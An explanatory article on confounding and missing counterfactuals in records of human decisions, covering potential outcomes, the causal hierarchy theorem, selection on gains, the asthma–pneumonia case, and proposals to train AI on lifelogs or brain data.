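# Confounding and missing counterfactuals in records of human decisions and their outcomes

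## What a decision record contains and what it leaves out

A decision record is a collection of cases, each giving a person's circumstances, the choice they made, and something measured about them later. Hospital files, population registers, long-running surveys and phone logs all qualify once somebody picks a choice to study. By convention, X stands for the recorded circumstances, A for the choice, or action, and Y for the outcome, so each case is a triple (X, A, Y).

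One example is a survey that follows people after they receive a job offer in another city. X contains their age, savings, family situation and current work. A is 1 for those who move and 0 for those who stay, and Y is how they rate their satisfaction with life a year later, on a scale from 0 to 10. In a medical example, X contains a heart patient's age, test results and other illnesses, A is either an operation or the standard treatment, and Y is the number of years the patient lives afterward.

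Judging a choice requires comparing two outcomes, but each triple in such a record contains only one. If the people who moved report that they are content, this doesn't show that moving is a good idea, because the record doesn't include how content they would have been had they stayed.

### Potential outcomes

A decision record leaves out the outcome the person would have had over the same period after choosing differently. Statisticians write Y(1) for a person's outcome under one choice and Y(0) for the outcome under the other, and call the pair potential outcomes. The counterfactual is whichever of the two belongs to the choice the person didn't make. The effect of the choice on that person is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0).

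The idea began with crop experiments. Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*, a translation of a 1923 Polish paper by the statistician better known as Jerzy Neyman, considers how to compare several crop varieties on a field divided into plots. Neyman gave every plot a set of "unknown potential yields", one for each variety. He pictured an urn for each variety, containing a ball for each plot marked with the yield that variety would give there. Drawing a ball from one urn makes the balls for the same plot vanish from all the others, because a plot sown with one variety cannot show what another would have produced. For the same reason, he had no direct way to calculate the correlation between two varieties' yields on the same plot, which his formula for the error in comparing them includes. He advised setting the correlation to 1, knowing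 that this could overstate the error.

Neyman was writing about field trials. Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, applied the same thinking to treatments in general, including those no experimenter had assigned. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the obstacle its current name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes on the same unit (a person, a plot, a machine), so nobody can observe the effect on that unit. One of his examples is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. We can observe her test score at the end, but not the score she would have had after a year of the ordinary programme.

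The table below shows the problem for six invented people who had the same job offer and the same recorded circumstances.

| Person | Choice | Satisfaction if moved, Y(1) | Satisfaction if stayed, Y(0) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | moved | 8 | ? | ? |
| Ben | moved | 7 | ? | ? |
| Chloe | moved | 9 | ? | ? |
| Dev | stayed | ? | 4 | ? |
| Elif | stayed | ? | 6 | ? |
| Farid | stayed | ? | 5 | ? |

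A record of a choice between two options is missing half of the potential outcomes, and more careful interviewing would not fill them in. The missing share is larger with three or more options, so *Problem of causal inference*, a textbook section on the subject, puts the missing information at 50% or more.

Suppose the blanks were 6, 8 and 7 for the three who moved and 5, 4 and 6 for the three who stayed. Then moving raised Ana's and Chloe's satisfaction by two points each and lowered Ben's by one. Now suppose the blanks were 9, 8 and 10 for the movers and 3, 5 and 4 for the others. Then moving lowers satisfaction by one point for all six people. The recorded half of the table is identical in both versions, so an analyst cannot tell from it which version is true.

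But Holland emphasized the word "observe". People often know a good deal about an outcome they did not see. Someone who flicks a light switch is confident that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. This confidence is usually justified, but it comes from an assumption about how lights behave. If the bulb had been flickering beforehand, they would be less sure. Holland called this approach the scientific solution. It assumes that the thing under study would behave now as it did before, or that two specimens are alike enough to stand in for each other, and it works well for laboratory equipment.

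Imbens and Rubin (2010), in *Causality*, consider it a mistake to treat one person at two different times as the same unit. A man who took an aspirin for Monday's headache and nothing for Thursday's has not seen both potential outcomes for either headache. Thursday's may have been milder to begin with, or he may have become less sensitive to the drug. This matters for life logs, where the same person appears to try both options repeatedly.

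Holland's other route, the statistical solution, uses the average effect over a group instead of the effect on one person. The average effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over a stated group of people, which equals the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0). Some people can therefore provide information about the first mean and other people about the second. In the first version of the invented table, the means are 6.5 and 6, so the average effect of moving is half a point. The group has to be stated because the average can differ between groups. In the same table, it is one point for those who moved and zero for those who stayed. Holland also warned that if effects differ a lot between people, the average may be irrelevant to the one person somebody cares about, however carefully it is estimated.

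Drawing up the two columns assumes that the alternative is definite. Imbens and Rubin discuss the remark "she got a good job because she went to college" and ask what she would have done instead, such as joining the army or an artists' colony. Y(0) differs between those two alternatives. Decision records often leave the alternative unclear, because they note what a person did but rarely what the person turned down. Drawing up the columns also assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on what others choose. In Imbens and Rubin's counterexample, two people are in the same room, and the first person's headache persists unless the second takes an aspirin and stops complaining. Similarly, if Ana and Ben are a couple, Ana's satisfaction in the new city depends on whether Ben came too, so she has four potential outcomes instead of two.

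### Observing a choice and fixing a choice

Two similar-looking averages need separate symbols. The first, E[Y | X, A=a], is the average outcome among people in circumstances X who chose a. A large enough record gives it directly. The second, E[Y | X, do(A=a)], is the average outcome that people in circumstances X would have if something outside them fixed their choice at a. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Causal Machine Learning for Healthcare and Precision Medicine* (Sanchez, Voisey and colleagues, 2022) explains that it denotes a system in which someone has intervened to set one variable, so that only things that depend on that variable change.

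In potential-outcomes notation, the observed average is the mean of Y(a) among those who chose a, and the interventional average is the mean of Y(a) over everyone with the same X. Holland drew this distinction in older symbols and added that the two averages need not be equal in general. Among the six invented people, the three who moved have an average satisfaction of 8 and the three who stayed have an average of 5, a gap of three points. If all six had moved, the average would have been 6.5, and if all six had stayed, it would have been 6. Most of the gap reflects who moved, since Ana, Ben and Chloe, the three movers, would have been more satisfied than the other three in either city. Sanchez and colleagues give a medical example of a confounder, a circumstance that affects both choice and outcome. Lifestyle can influence both whether people take a drug and how fast their memory declines.

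Random assignment makes the two averages equal. If a lottery decides who moves, then moving is unrelated to a person's savings, temperament or prospects, and in particular to their Y(1) and Y(0). The movers are then a random sample of the whole group, so their average outcome estimates the group's mean Y(1), and the stayers' average outcome estimates its mean Y(0). There are twenty ways to pick three movers from the six people in the table. Across these twenty draws, the gap between movers and stayers ranges from −2 to +3, and its mean is exactly 0.5, the true average effect. Any single draw can still mislead. The split that the six people chose for themselves is one of the twenty, and it is the one with the largest gap. An imbalance that large is very unlikely in a trial with thousands of participants.

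The choices in an ordinary decision record were not assigned at random. People moved because they wanted to, and surgeons operated because they thought it wise. Rubin (1972), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Experimental and Observational Studies*, concluded that researchers should randomise whenever they can, but that carefully controlled nonrandomised data are a reasonable and necessary basis for estimating effects in many cases. Most of the choices that shape a life, such as marriages and careers, have to be studied with nonrandomised data because nobody will assign them at random.

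### Imitation, prediction and effect

Readers of a decision record often run three questions together, and the notation helps to pull them apart.

The probability of each choice A given X describes what people do in circumstances X. A model can learn this probability without any data on outcomes, and can then imitate those people's choices. Trained on the heart patients, it would recommend operations for the kind of patient surgeons usually operate on.

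E[Y | X, A=a] is the expected outcome for someone in circumstances X who has chosen a. We can use it to predict what will happen next, and for many purposes that is enough. For example, a hospital can forecast how many beds it will need next winter without knowing what causes patients to need them, as long as its doctors keep making decisions as they did when the record was made.

To know what would have happened otherwise, we need the effect of the decision, Y(1) − Y(0), or an average of it. Suppose that surgeons operate mainly on robust patients and that the operation shortens every patient's life by a year. One model could imitate the surgeons perfectly, and another could forecast survival perfectly. The second model would correctly forecast longer lives for patients who had the operation than for those who did not, but a patient who chose the operation because of that comparison would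 die a year sooner.

Whether an action served someone well is a question of the third kind. *Problem of causal inference* describes a patient called Joyce who receives standard treatment and lives another four years. She would have died after one year with the new surgery, so the standard treatment served her well, even though four years may look like a poor result on its own. No one could learn from her file what would have happened with the surgery. By contrast, Ben would have had a satisfaction score of 8 if he had stayed, according to the first version of the table, so leaving served him less well, even though his actual score of 7 looks like a success.

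An analyst can test a model that imitates decisions or predicts outcomes by holding back some cases, having the model guess A or Y, and comparing the guesses with the record. Estimates of effects can't be tested this way, because the record has no column for effects. This is why Sanchez and colleagues regard estimating a treatment's effect as fundamentally different from standard supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labeled with the right answer. They add that precision medicine aims to decide between treatments, which requires knowing the outcome under each, rather than to predict a patient's disease with near-perfect accuracy.

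### Why train a general AI on such records

Models trained on electronic health records already forecast how diseases progress. Some researchers have the broader aim of teaching a general-purpose AI about people from records of how they live and decide. They start from the premise that today's large models learn mostly from text, which captures little of the thinking behind it.

*Lifelogging for Alignment & Immortality*, a 2024 proposal, argues that published writing is the revised end product of an inner dialogue, which itself reflects a lifetime of experience. As a remedy, it suggests having thousands of volunteers wear body-mounted cameras during all their waking hours for several years. A budget for 1,000 volunteers recording 14 hours a day for five years puts the cost at roughly $1.4 million, for about 25,550 hours of footage per person and about 2,900 years of footage in all. A model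 trained on this footage would predict a person's next actions from everything that person had previously recorded.

The author hopes that such a model would have values no worse than those of the people it imitates, and that its intelligence would stay near the human level, at least at first, which should lower the risk of deception or dangerous inventions. Developers could choose to imitate people who want to work on AI safety and set the copies to that work. Volunteers might also gain a kind of digital afterlife. The author acknowledges that video does not capture inner thoughts, and that a model that has seen only behaviour could learn mental shortcuts unlike a human's and then act badly in unfamiliar situations. The author considers this risk modest, expecting years of footage to constrain the model tightly. This is a conjecture about how well the model would imitate people, and nobody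 had collected the footage to test it. The author does not claim that the model would learn which of the volunteers' choices turned out better for them than the alternatives would have.

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, January 2026) suggests capturing people's inner thoughts by adding brain recordings to the usual training data of foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. Developers now align these models with human values largely by having people rate the models' answers, but Donoso argues that a rating captures only part of how a person values something. In the first of two proposed methods, raters would wear electrodes or lie in a scanner while they judge answers, and signals of reward, confidence or surprise would supplement their scores. A confident rating could then count for more than a hesitant one. The second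 method would record people's brain activity as they reason through problems, and use signs that they are doubting one approach or considering another to guide a model's own step-by-step reasoning.

Donoso hypothesizes that brain data could help produce models that match human values better and reason more dependably, but lists several difficulties: the data are noisy, scarce and different from person to person, activity in a brain region does not directly reveal a mental process, and such intimate recordings need stronger consent and privacy rules than text does. This approach also aims to capture how people think and value things, and the paper does not claim to recover the results of options they declined.

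Cameras would still add much to X that a survey omits, such as a tense conversation on the evening before a decision. Brain recordings might add the person's estimate of each option at the moment of choosing, including the one they rejected. But that estimate is a forecast and could be wrong. If Ben had been in a scanner while he weighed the job offer, the recording might have shown how much he expected to enjoy staying, but Y(0) in his row would still be blank.

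## How circumstances drive both the choice and the outcome

People who quit a job without another one lined up can often afford to. Savings make it easier to leave, and they also make the following year more pleasant, whether or not the person leaves. If an analyst compares quitters with stayers, part of the difference in their satisfaction will come from savings. Mixing up the effect of savings with the effect of quitting in this way is called confounding, and savings are the confounder. A confounder has to be in place before the choice. A quitter's lower income six months later is a result of quitting, so it is part of the effect of quitting.

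### Splitting the observed gap

A short derivation separates the two parts. Let A be 1 for quitting and 0 for staying. The gap that an analyst can calculate is E[Y | A=1] − E[Y | A=0]. Since quitters reveal their Y(1) and stayers reveal their Y(0), this equals E[Y(1) | A=1] − E[Y(0) | A=0]. Now subtract and add E[Y(0) | A=1], the average satisfaction that the quitters would have had if they had stayed:

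observed gap = (E[Y(1) | A=1] − E[Y(0) | A=1]) + (E[Y(0) | A=1] − E[Y(0) | A=0])

The first bracket is the average effect of quitting on those who quit. The second is the difference the two groups would have shown if nobody had quit. The equation holds for any decision record because it only subtracts and adds the same number, but that number is a counterfactual average, which the record doesn't contain.

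This example uses 1,000 invented workers, half of whom have savings and family support. The record has no column for support, but the table below includes it.

| Workers | Quit | Stayed | Satisfied quitters | Satisfied stayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With support | 400 | 100 | 280 (70%) | 80 (80%) |
| Without support | 100 | 400 | 30 (30%) | 160 (40%) |
| All | 500 | 500 | 310 (62%) | 240 (48%) |

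Suppose that quitters and stayers with the same level of support are otherwise alike. Then quitting lowers the chance of being satisfied by 10 percentage points, whether or not people have support. But an analyst who has only the bottom row finds that quitters are 14 points more likely to be satisfied.

Had the 500 quitters stayed, 80% of the 400 with support and 40% of the 100 without it would have been satisfied, a total of 360 people, or 72%. Only 62% were satisfied after quitting, so the first bracket is 62 − 72 = −10 percentage points. Of the stayers, 48% were satisfied, so the second bracket is 72 − 48 = +24 points. The observed gap is −10 + 24 = +14 points.

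Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, give a formula for the error on each side of such a comparison. For each level of the hidden circumstance, the formula multiplies the average outcome under the choice by the difference between that level's share among people who made the choice and its share among everyone, then adds up the results. For quitting, this gives 70 × (0.8 − 0.5) + 30 × (0.2 − 0.5) = +12, so the quitters' 62% is 12 points higher than the 50% who would be satisfied if all 1,000 people quit. For staying, the same calculation gives −12, so the stayers' rate is 12 points lower than the 60% who would be satisfied if everyone stayed. Both errors would be zero if support were equally common among quitters and stayers, or if it made no difference to satisfaction.

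### Two worlds with one record

In a second imagined world, support affects neither quitting nor satisfaction. Workers toss a coin to decide, and 500 of them quit. In any large group of these workers, 62% would be satisfied if they quit and 48% if they stayed, so quitting raises the share who are satisfied by 14 percentage points. As in the first world, the record contains 310 satisfied quitters, 190 dissatisfied quitters, 240 satisfied stayers and 260 dissatisfied stayers. But if everyone quit instead of staying, the share of satisfied people would fall from 60% to 50% in the first world and rise from 48% to 62% in the second.

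The answer to a causal question is identified if unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, would determine it. Here the data alone don't determine it, because two different answers fit the same counts. If the analyst assumes no unmeasured confounding, only the second world remains and the answer is +14, but the analyst can't confirm that assumption from the four counts.

The counts do rule out some answers. If everyone had quit, between 310 and 810 people would have been satisfied: the 310 satisfied quitters, plus anywhere from none to all of the 500 stayers. If everyone had stayed, the number would have been between 240 and 740. The average effect of quitting on all 1,000 people therefore lies between −43 and +57 percentage points, so the counts can't show whether quitting helps or harms on average.

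A larger record reduces random error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, but it does not remove confounding. With 1,000 workers, the usual 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 8 to 20 points. With a million, it runs from about 13.8 to 14.2. In the first world, where the true effect is −10, the estimate from the larger record is still 24 points too high, because the additional workers decide in the same way as the earlier ones.

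Collecting records from more places does not necessarily help either. Some medical researchers hope to isolate biology by looking for patterns that hold in every hospital, reasoning that practices vary between hospitals but biology does not. In *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) proved that observational records cannot establish shared biology in this way under their general model of how hospitals produce data. Agreement between hospitals does not prove shared biology, and when results differ, any explanation in which biology is the same everywhere has an alternative in which biology varies but the records are identical. In one of their worked examples, outcomes differ by 9.6 percentage points between sites with the same biology, because the hospitals treat different mixes of patients and the summary of each patient leaves out some of what matters.

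### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, showed how general the problem is. They represent the world as a structural causal model. This consists of background factors, the probabilities of their values, and a function for each remaining variable that determines its value from the background factors and other variables. Such a model answers questions at three levels, which Pearl associates with seeing, doing and imagining. In the job example, these levels correspond to three questions:

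- How satisfied are the people who quit?
- How satisfied would people be if something made them all quit?
- Would a particular dissatisfied quitter have been satisfied if she had stayed?

According to the causal hierarchy theorem, complete knowledge of one level leaves some question at a higher level open for almost every structural causal model. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because for any true model, another model generates the same observations but implies a different result for some intervention.

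The proof works by constructing the rival model. If the variables in the true model depend on one another, the rival can have a single hidden factor that determines all of them, so that none affects any other. In the job example, the hidden factor would sort people into satisfied quitters, dissatisfied quitters, satisfied stayers and dissatisfied stayers, and quitting would have no effect on satisfaction. If the variables don't depend on one another, the rival can include an effect that never shows up in the data.

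Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which half the patients receive a treatment, half recover, and recovery is equally common with and without the treatment. The treatment might be useless, or there might be four equally common kinds of patient, one of which recovers only with the treatment and never receives it. In the second case, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters. So a record with no correlation between treatment and recovery doesn't show that the treatment has no effect.

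Despite the theorem, researchers can sometimes learn about causes from observational data. Bareinboim and colleagues say that it is not a general impossibility result, and much of their work concerns assumptions that make such inferences possible. Two of them, Ibeling and Icard, proved a related theorem in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) and noted that researchers usually get around the barrier by considering only models that satisfy certain causal assumptions. The theorem also allows data to answer some causal questions, or to narrow the possible answers, as the limits of −43 and +57 do. Simple comparisons can also be correct, as comparing quitters with stayers is in the coin-tossing world, but an analyst needs information from outside the record, such as knowledge of the coin, to justify trusting them.

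### Sicker patients and healthier habits

One common pattern of confounding in medicine is confounding by indication, which arises when doctors treat patients because their prospects are poor. Suppose a drug raises survival by 5 percentage points among those who take it, but these patients were so ill that without it their survival would have been 20 points below that of untreated patients. The observed gap is 5 − 20 = −15 points, so the drug appears to lower survival when it actually raises it.

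The same pattern makes leaving people without help look safer than it is. Coston and colleagues describe settings where staff have given protective help to the cases at highest risk. A model trained only on the cases that went without help will underestimate the danger of withholding help in general. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) describes a similar problem in driving logs, where road and weather conditions affect both whether a driver brakes and whether there is an accident. If the log omits ice on the road, braking may appear to cause crashes.

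Healthy-user bias usually works in the other direction. People who take a daily vitamin are also more likely to exercise, avoid smoking and keep their medical appointments. Even if the vitamin does nothing, its users may live longer than non-users, and the whole gap would have existed without it. Many epidemiologists suspect that this bias contributed to early, favourable findings about hormone therapy after menopause.

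Both patterns can be present in the same record. Doctors may prescribe blood-pressure pills to patients at high risk of a stroke, while the most careful of those patients are the ones who keep taking them. The patients' high risk makes the pills look worse, and their careful habits make the pills look better. Unless an analyst knows which bias is larger, they can't tell whether the observed gap overstates or understates the pills' effect.

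### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and other institutions wanted to reduce the cost of treating pneumonia by identifying patients who could safely recover at home. They trained several kinds of model to predict who would die. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes one dataset of 14,199 adults with pneumonia, taken from a database of 78 hospitals. About 11% of the patients died.

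*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models for predicting pneumonia patients' risk of death. On one dataset, they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each of the patient's characteristics. A score of 1 means that a model always ranks patients who died as riskier than patients who survived, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance. A less accurate program that produced readable if-then rules had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

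The doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so the researchers asked them about the rule. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account from a conference of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals regard them as high-risk, admit them immediately, sometimes straight to intensive care, and treat them aggressively. This care probably brought their death rate below that of other patients. Caruana and colleagues present this explanation as established, although the doctors offered it only as likely.

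The rule correctly predicted outcomes for asthmatic patients who received the usual hospital care, so testing it on more patients from the same hospitals would have supported it. Using it to send asthmatic patients home would have caused harm by taking away the care that made the prediction true. In the notation introduced earlier, the researchers needed to know E[Y | X, do(A = home)], but their models had learned to predict outcomes under hospital care. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged that using their data for this purpose meant assuming that patients who rarely died in hospital would do no worse at home.

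The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. The rule-learning program had found the asthma pattern, so the networks had surely found it too. The researchers could have repaired this fault, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they could not see what else the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues suggest that if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive care, a network might have classed them as low-risk and recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but anyone could see the weight responsible and change it.

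About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on the 14,199 patients. The model includes a separate graph of how each characteristic affects the predicted risk, and charts for a few pairs of characteristics. It scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and the asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were also associated with lower predicted risk. The researchers suspect that these patients too had received earlier and more aggressive care. They propose that experts delete or redraw graphs that show such patterns.

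Readable graphs make such errors easier to catch, but they are a limited remedy. The correct height for the asthma graph has to come from medical knowledge, since nobody in the data was treated at home. An expert is also likely to question only the graphs that look odd. In the model, risk rises with age, as a doctor would expect, but differences in care could have made the rise too steep or too shallow. If the researchers had deleted the asthma column instead, a neural network might still have identified many of the same patients by their wheezing, which was also recorded.

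### What experts know but do not record

Skilled decision-makers make confounding worse when they act on information that never reaches the record. Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, consider it reasonable to assume no unmeasured confounding when the past decisions were made by an algorithm that the analyst fully controls, as in automated pricing. They think the assumption rarely holds when people made the decisions. A physician's choice may depend on a patient's lifestyle, mental state or appearance at the bedside, which can also affect the patient's recovery.

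Gao and Yin illustrate the danger with a small calculation. In their example, patients who look identical in the record belong to two equally large groups. Patients in the first group gain 2 points of benefit if treated and none if left alone, while those in the second gain none if treated and 1 point if left alone. The doctors notice a sign that the record omits, and treat 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Their decisions produce an average benefit of 1.2 points per patient, compared with 1.0 if everyone were treated.

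But most of the treated patients come from the group that benefits, so their average in the record is 1.6. An algorithm that assumes no unmeasured confounding would conclude that treating everyone beats the doctors' judgement. The error grows as the doctors become more skilful. The treated average would be 1.0, the correct figure for treating everyone, if they treated patients at random, and 2.0 if they recognised every patient's group and always chose the better option.

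Sometimes an organisation has the missing information but doesn't give it to the model. Coston and colleagues discuss hotlines for reporting child abuse, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The workers hear everything the caller says. The hotline may record the call, but its software cannot analyse speech quickly enough to use it in a risk score. An organisation may also exclude a characteristic such as race from its model for legal or ethical reasons, even though race may have influenced past decisions. If its developers also leave the characteristic out of training, they turn a measured confounder into a missing one.

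Experts' judgement also affects what they choose to measure. Shahin and colleagues cite earlier research showing that, for most common laboratory tests, the presence and timing of an order predict three-year survival independently of the result. In the pneumonia data, a value of zero for blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney trouble, meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. The model of Caruana and colleagues learned to associate a zero with lower risk, probably because doctors tended not to order the test for patients who looked well. A model can use such clues to improve its predictions, but a missing test reflects only part of what the doctor saw.

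Records can also omit why doctors stopped a treatment. Liao and colleagues warn that doctors often withdraw treatment when a dying patient moves to comfort care, which aims to relieve suffering instead of prolonging life. If the record leaves out the move to comfort care, a system that learns from it may recommend withdrawing treatment from patients who could still recover.

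## When people choose what they expect to suit them

Someone who picks up languages easily has more to gain from a job abroad than someone who struggles with them, and is also more likely to apply for one. Even if both would have been equally content at home, the satisfaction of those who went abroad is a poor guide to how satisfied those who stayed would have been there. Economists call it selection on gains when people choose an action because they expect it to benefit them more than it would benefit others.

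Selection on gains differs from the confounding that savings cause when people quit their jobs. Savings distort the observed gap in outcomes because quitters and stayers would have differed even if nobody had quit. Selection on gains can be strong even when the two groups would have had the same average outcomes without the action. The gap then correctly measures the action's average effect on the people who chose it, and the mistake is applying it to anyone else.

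### The Roy model

Economists usually describe such choices with the Roy model. Its name comes from A. D. Roy, who in 1951 considered how workers sort themselves into hunters and fishers. In a simple version, each person compares the gain they expect with a cost, C, and chooses A = 1 when

expected value of Y(1) − Y(0), given what the person knows > C

The cost covers whatever the outcome leaves out, such as fees, effort or the pain of saying goodbye.

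In a hypothetical example, 1,000 office workers could retrain as electricians. Each earns £3,000 a month and would still earn that by staying in the office. Retraining would cost each of them £200 a month in loan repayments. They differ in their aptitude for the new trade, and each knows their own aptitude, but the record omits it.

| Workers | Change in monthly pay from retraining | Decision |
|---|---|---|
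| 200 | +£800 | retrain |
| 200 | +£400 | retrain |
| 200 | +£200 | torn, but stay |
| 200 | −£600 | stay |
| 200 | −£1,100 | stay |

The 400 workers who retrain gain £600 a month on average. The 600 who stay would have lost £500 a month on average if they had retrained. If all 1,000 retrained, average pay would fall by £60 a month. The 200 workers on the margin would gain £200, which is what retraining costs, so they are undecided.

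The record contains electricians earning £3,600 on average and office workers earning £3,000. The gap of £600 is the true effect on those who retrained, because without retraining everyone would have earned the same. It is wrong as an estimate for everyone by

effect on choosers − effect on everyone = (1 − p) × (effect on choosers − effect on non-choosers)

where p is the share who chose the action. Here that is 0.6 × (600 + 500) = £660, the distance from −£60 to £600. Aptitude is still a confounder in the broad sense, and an analyst who could measure it would solve the problem. But comparing workers with the same current pay would not help, because they all have the same current pay.

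The right average depends on the question. Suppose the government pays half the fees, cutting the cost to £100 a month. The 200 torn workers then retrain, which raises the share of electricians from 40% to 60% and average pay across all 1,000 workers from £3,240 to £3,280. Dividing the £40 rise in average pay by the 0.2 rise in the share gives £200, the average gain among the workers the subsidy brought in. A subsidy large enough to attract the next 200 workers would lower average pay by £120, and the same division would give −£600.

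### Returns to college

College is the classic real case. In *Education and Self-Selection* (1979), Willis and Rosen applied this kind of model to the earnings of American men and concluded that both those who went to college and those who stopped after high school had chosen according to their strengths. The men who went to college earned more than similar men who stopped after high school would have earned with a college education, and the men who stopped earned more than the college group would have earned without college. No single ranking of people from less to more able fits that pattern. If Willis and Rosen were right, a plain comparison of earnings understates what college did for those who attended, because without it they would have earned less than the men they are compared with.

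Carneiro, Heckman and Vytlacil (2010), in *Estimating Marginal Returns to Education*, a paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2011, examined how the return varies with people's inclination to attend. Their method, local instrumental variables, works like the subsidy calculation in very small steps. It relies on something that makes attendance more likely but has no other connection with later earnings. Lower tuition might be an example. As the probability of attending, p, rises for this reason, less and less eager people enrol. The slope of average earnings at each point gives the return for the people who are just being drawn in:

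return for people on the margin at p = change in E[Y | P = p] ÷ change in p

One study found higher returns to college among people whose unrecorded traits made them more likely to attend. It estimated very low returns for the additional students whom some policy changes would bring in. The average graduate's gain may therefore be a poor forecast for a school leaver who is unsure about college.

We would expect this result if students knew roughly what college would do for them, but it doesn't prove that they do. Well-connected parents, for example, might make a child more likely to attend and also help them turn a degree into a good job. Returns would then be higher among the students keenest to attend, even if none of them had thought about earnings.

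### The argument from choice

If people choose partly by what they expect to gain, their choices contain some information about benefits. A bolder argument holds that choices already reveal what serves people, so that nobody needs to see the outcomes at all. Economists reason in a similar way when they infer preferences from what shoppers buy. The argument needs four premises:

1. Information: people know their own circumstances and the options open to them.
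2. Foresight: they can predict how each option would turn out for them.
3. Freedom from constraint: they are able to take the option they judge best.
4. Self-control: they actually take it.

If all four hold, the option each person chose was the best one for them, or at least the best bet at the time. They hold for the 1,000 office workers, so every one of them chose well. That is why the electricians' pay is such bad evidence about what retraining would do for the others. As with Gao and Yin's doctors, the better people choose, the less somebody who chose differently can learn from their results.

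The information premise is quite plausible. People know how their marriage feels or how tired their job leaves them, and surveys capture little of this. When a recorded choice looks foolish, the person may have acted on information that wasn't recorded.

### When a sound choice looks like a mistake

This problem directly affects inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring goals from behaviour. Given a log of situations and actions, the algorithm searches for a reward function (a score for each action in each situation) that would make the logged actions the best available. It therefore starts from something like the argument from choice.

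*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Treatment A suits patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B suits the rest. Doctors check blood pressure and always choose the right treatment, but nobody records the reading. The records would therefore show seemingly identical patients receiving different treatments. From these, a standard algorithm might wrongly infer that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were poor.

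The researchers propose measuring how much missing information it would take to make the recorded decisions look optimal. Their algorithm first finds the reward function that best explains the actions from the recorded information alone. It then holds that function fixed and adds adjustments for each case, such as one patient's hospital stay, keeping them as small as possible. The measure is the average size of these adjustments.

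They tested it in a simulated navigation task where they knew what was missing. At one place, an expert turned left or right according to a hidden signal. Standard inverse reinforcement learning predicted 67.9% of the actions there, and the adjusted version predicted 99.6%, with an average adjustment of 1.2. The adjustment grew to 2.7 when two independent signals governed two turns, but was 1.1 when one signal governed both, so its size tracked the amount of hidden information rather than the number of turns.

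They then used real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, in which clinicians could give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. Given the time and 14 clinical measurements, the standard method matched 63% of the decisions. Small adjustments for each stay, with an average size of 5.63, raised this to 89%. When the researchers hid everything except the time, the average size rose to 13.66. It barely changed when they added back only measurements that gave little information about treatment.

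So missing information could explain many of the decisions that looked inconsistent, but Benac and colleagues can't show that it does, because they assume that the clinicians acted almost optimally. If two doctors disagreed, or one made a mistake, the algorithm would still find adjustments that made both look right. The researchers acknowledge that choosing between these explanations depends on whether one trusts the record or the doctors more. An odd-looking choice is therefore only weak evidence of a mistake, and it isn't evidence that the doctor knew something missing from the record.

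### Foresight, constraint and self-control

People can know their circumstances without knowing how a choice will turn out. Some evidence on foresight comes from an experiment that the economist Steven Levitt reported in *Heads or Tails* (2020). He invited people who were struggling with a decision to toss a virtual coin, and asked them beforehand how likely they were to make the change they were considering. Among those who said they were certain to make it, about 80% had done so two months later if the coin favoured the change, and fewer than half if it didn't.

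Even after accounting for the coin toss, when people's stated probability of making a change was ten percentage points higher, the share who made it was only about six points higher for important decisions and about three points higher for minor ones. If their forecasts had been accurate, the share would have been ten points higher. These people were predicting their own behaviour over two months, and predicting how satisfied they would be afterwards is probably harder.

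Visitors to the website did not seem to lack general facts. The site showed each of them a randomly chosen fact about their decision. Some people thinking of leaving a job read that vacancies were rising, and others read that the unemployed were happier than people who disliked their jobs. Levitt found no significant difference in what they went on to do. A fact about the average worker may not be much help to someone who is unsure about their own boss and prospects.

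Constraints weaken the argument in a different way. Suppose one of the office workers would gain £800 a month as an electrician but cannot get a loan for the fees. She stays, and her row in the record looks the same as that of a colleague who would have lost £1,100. She can be fitted into the Roy model by assigning her a very high cost, but then her choice shows only that the gain was smaller than the cost, not that the office suited her better. Other people can also block a choice, as when an employer rejects an application or a partner turns down a proposal.

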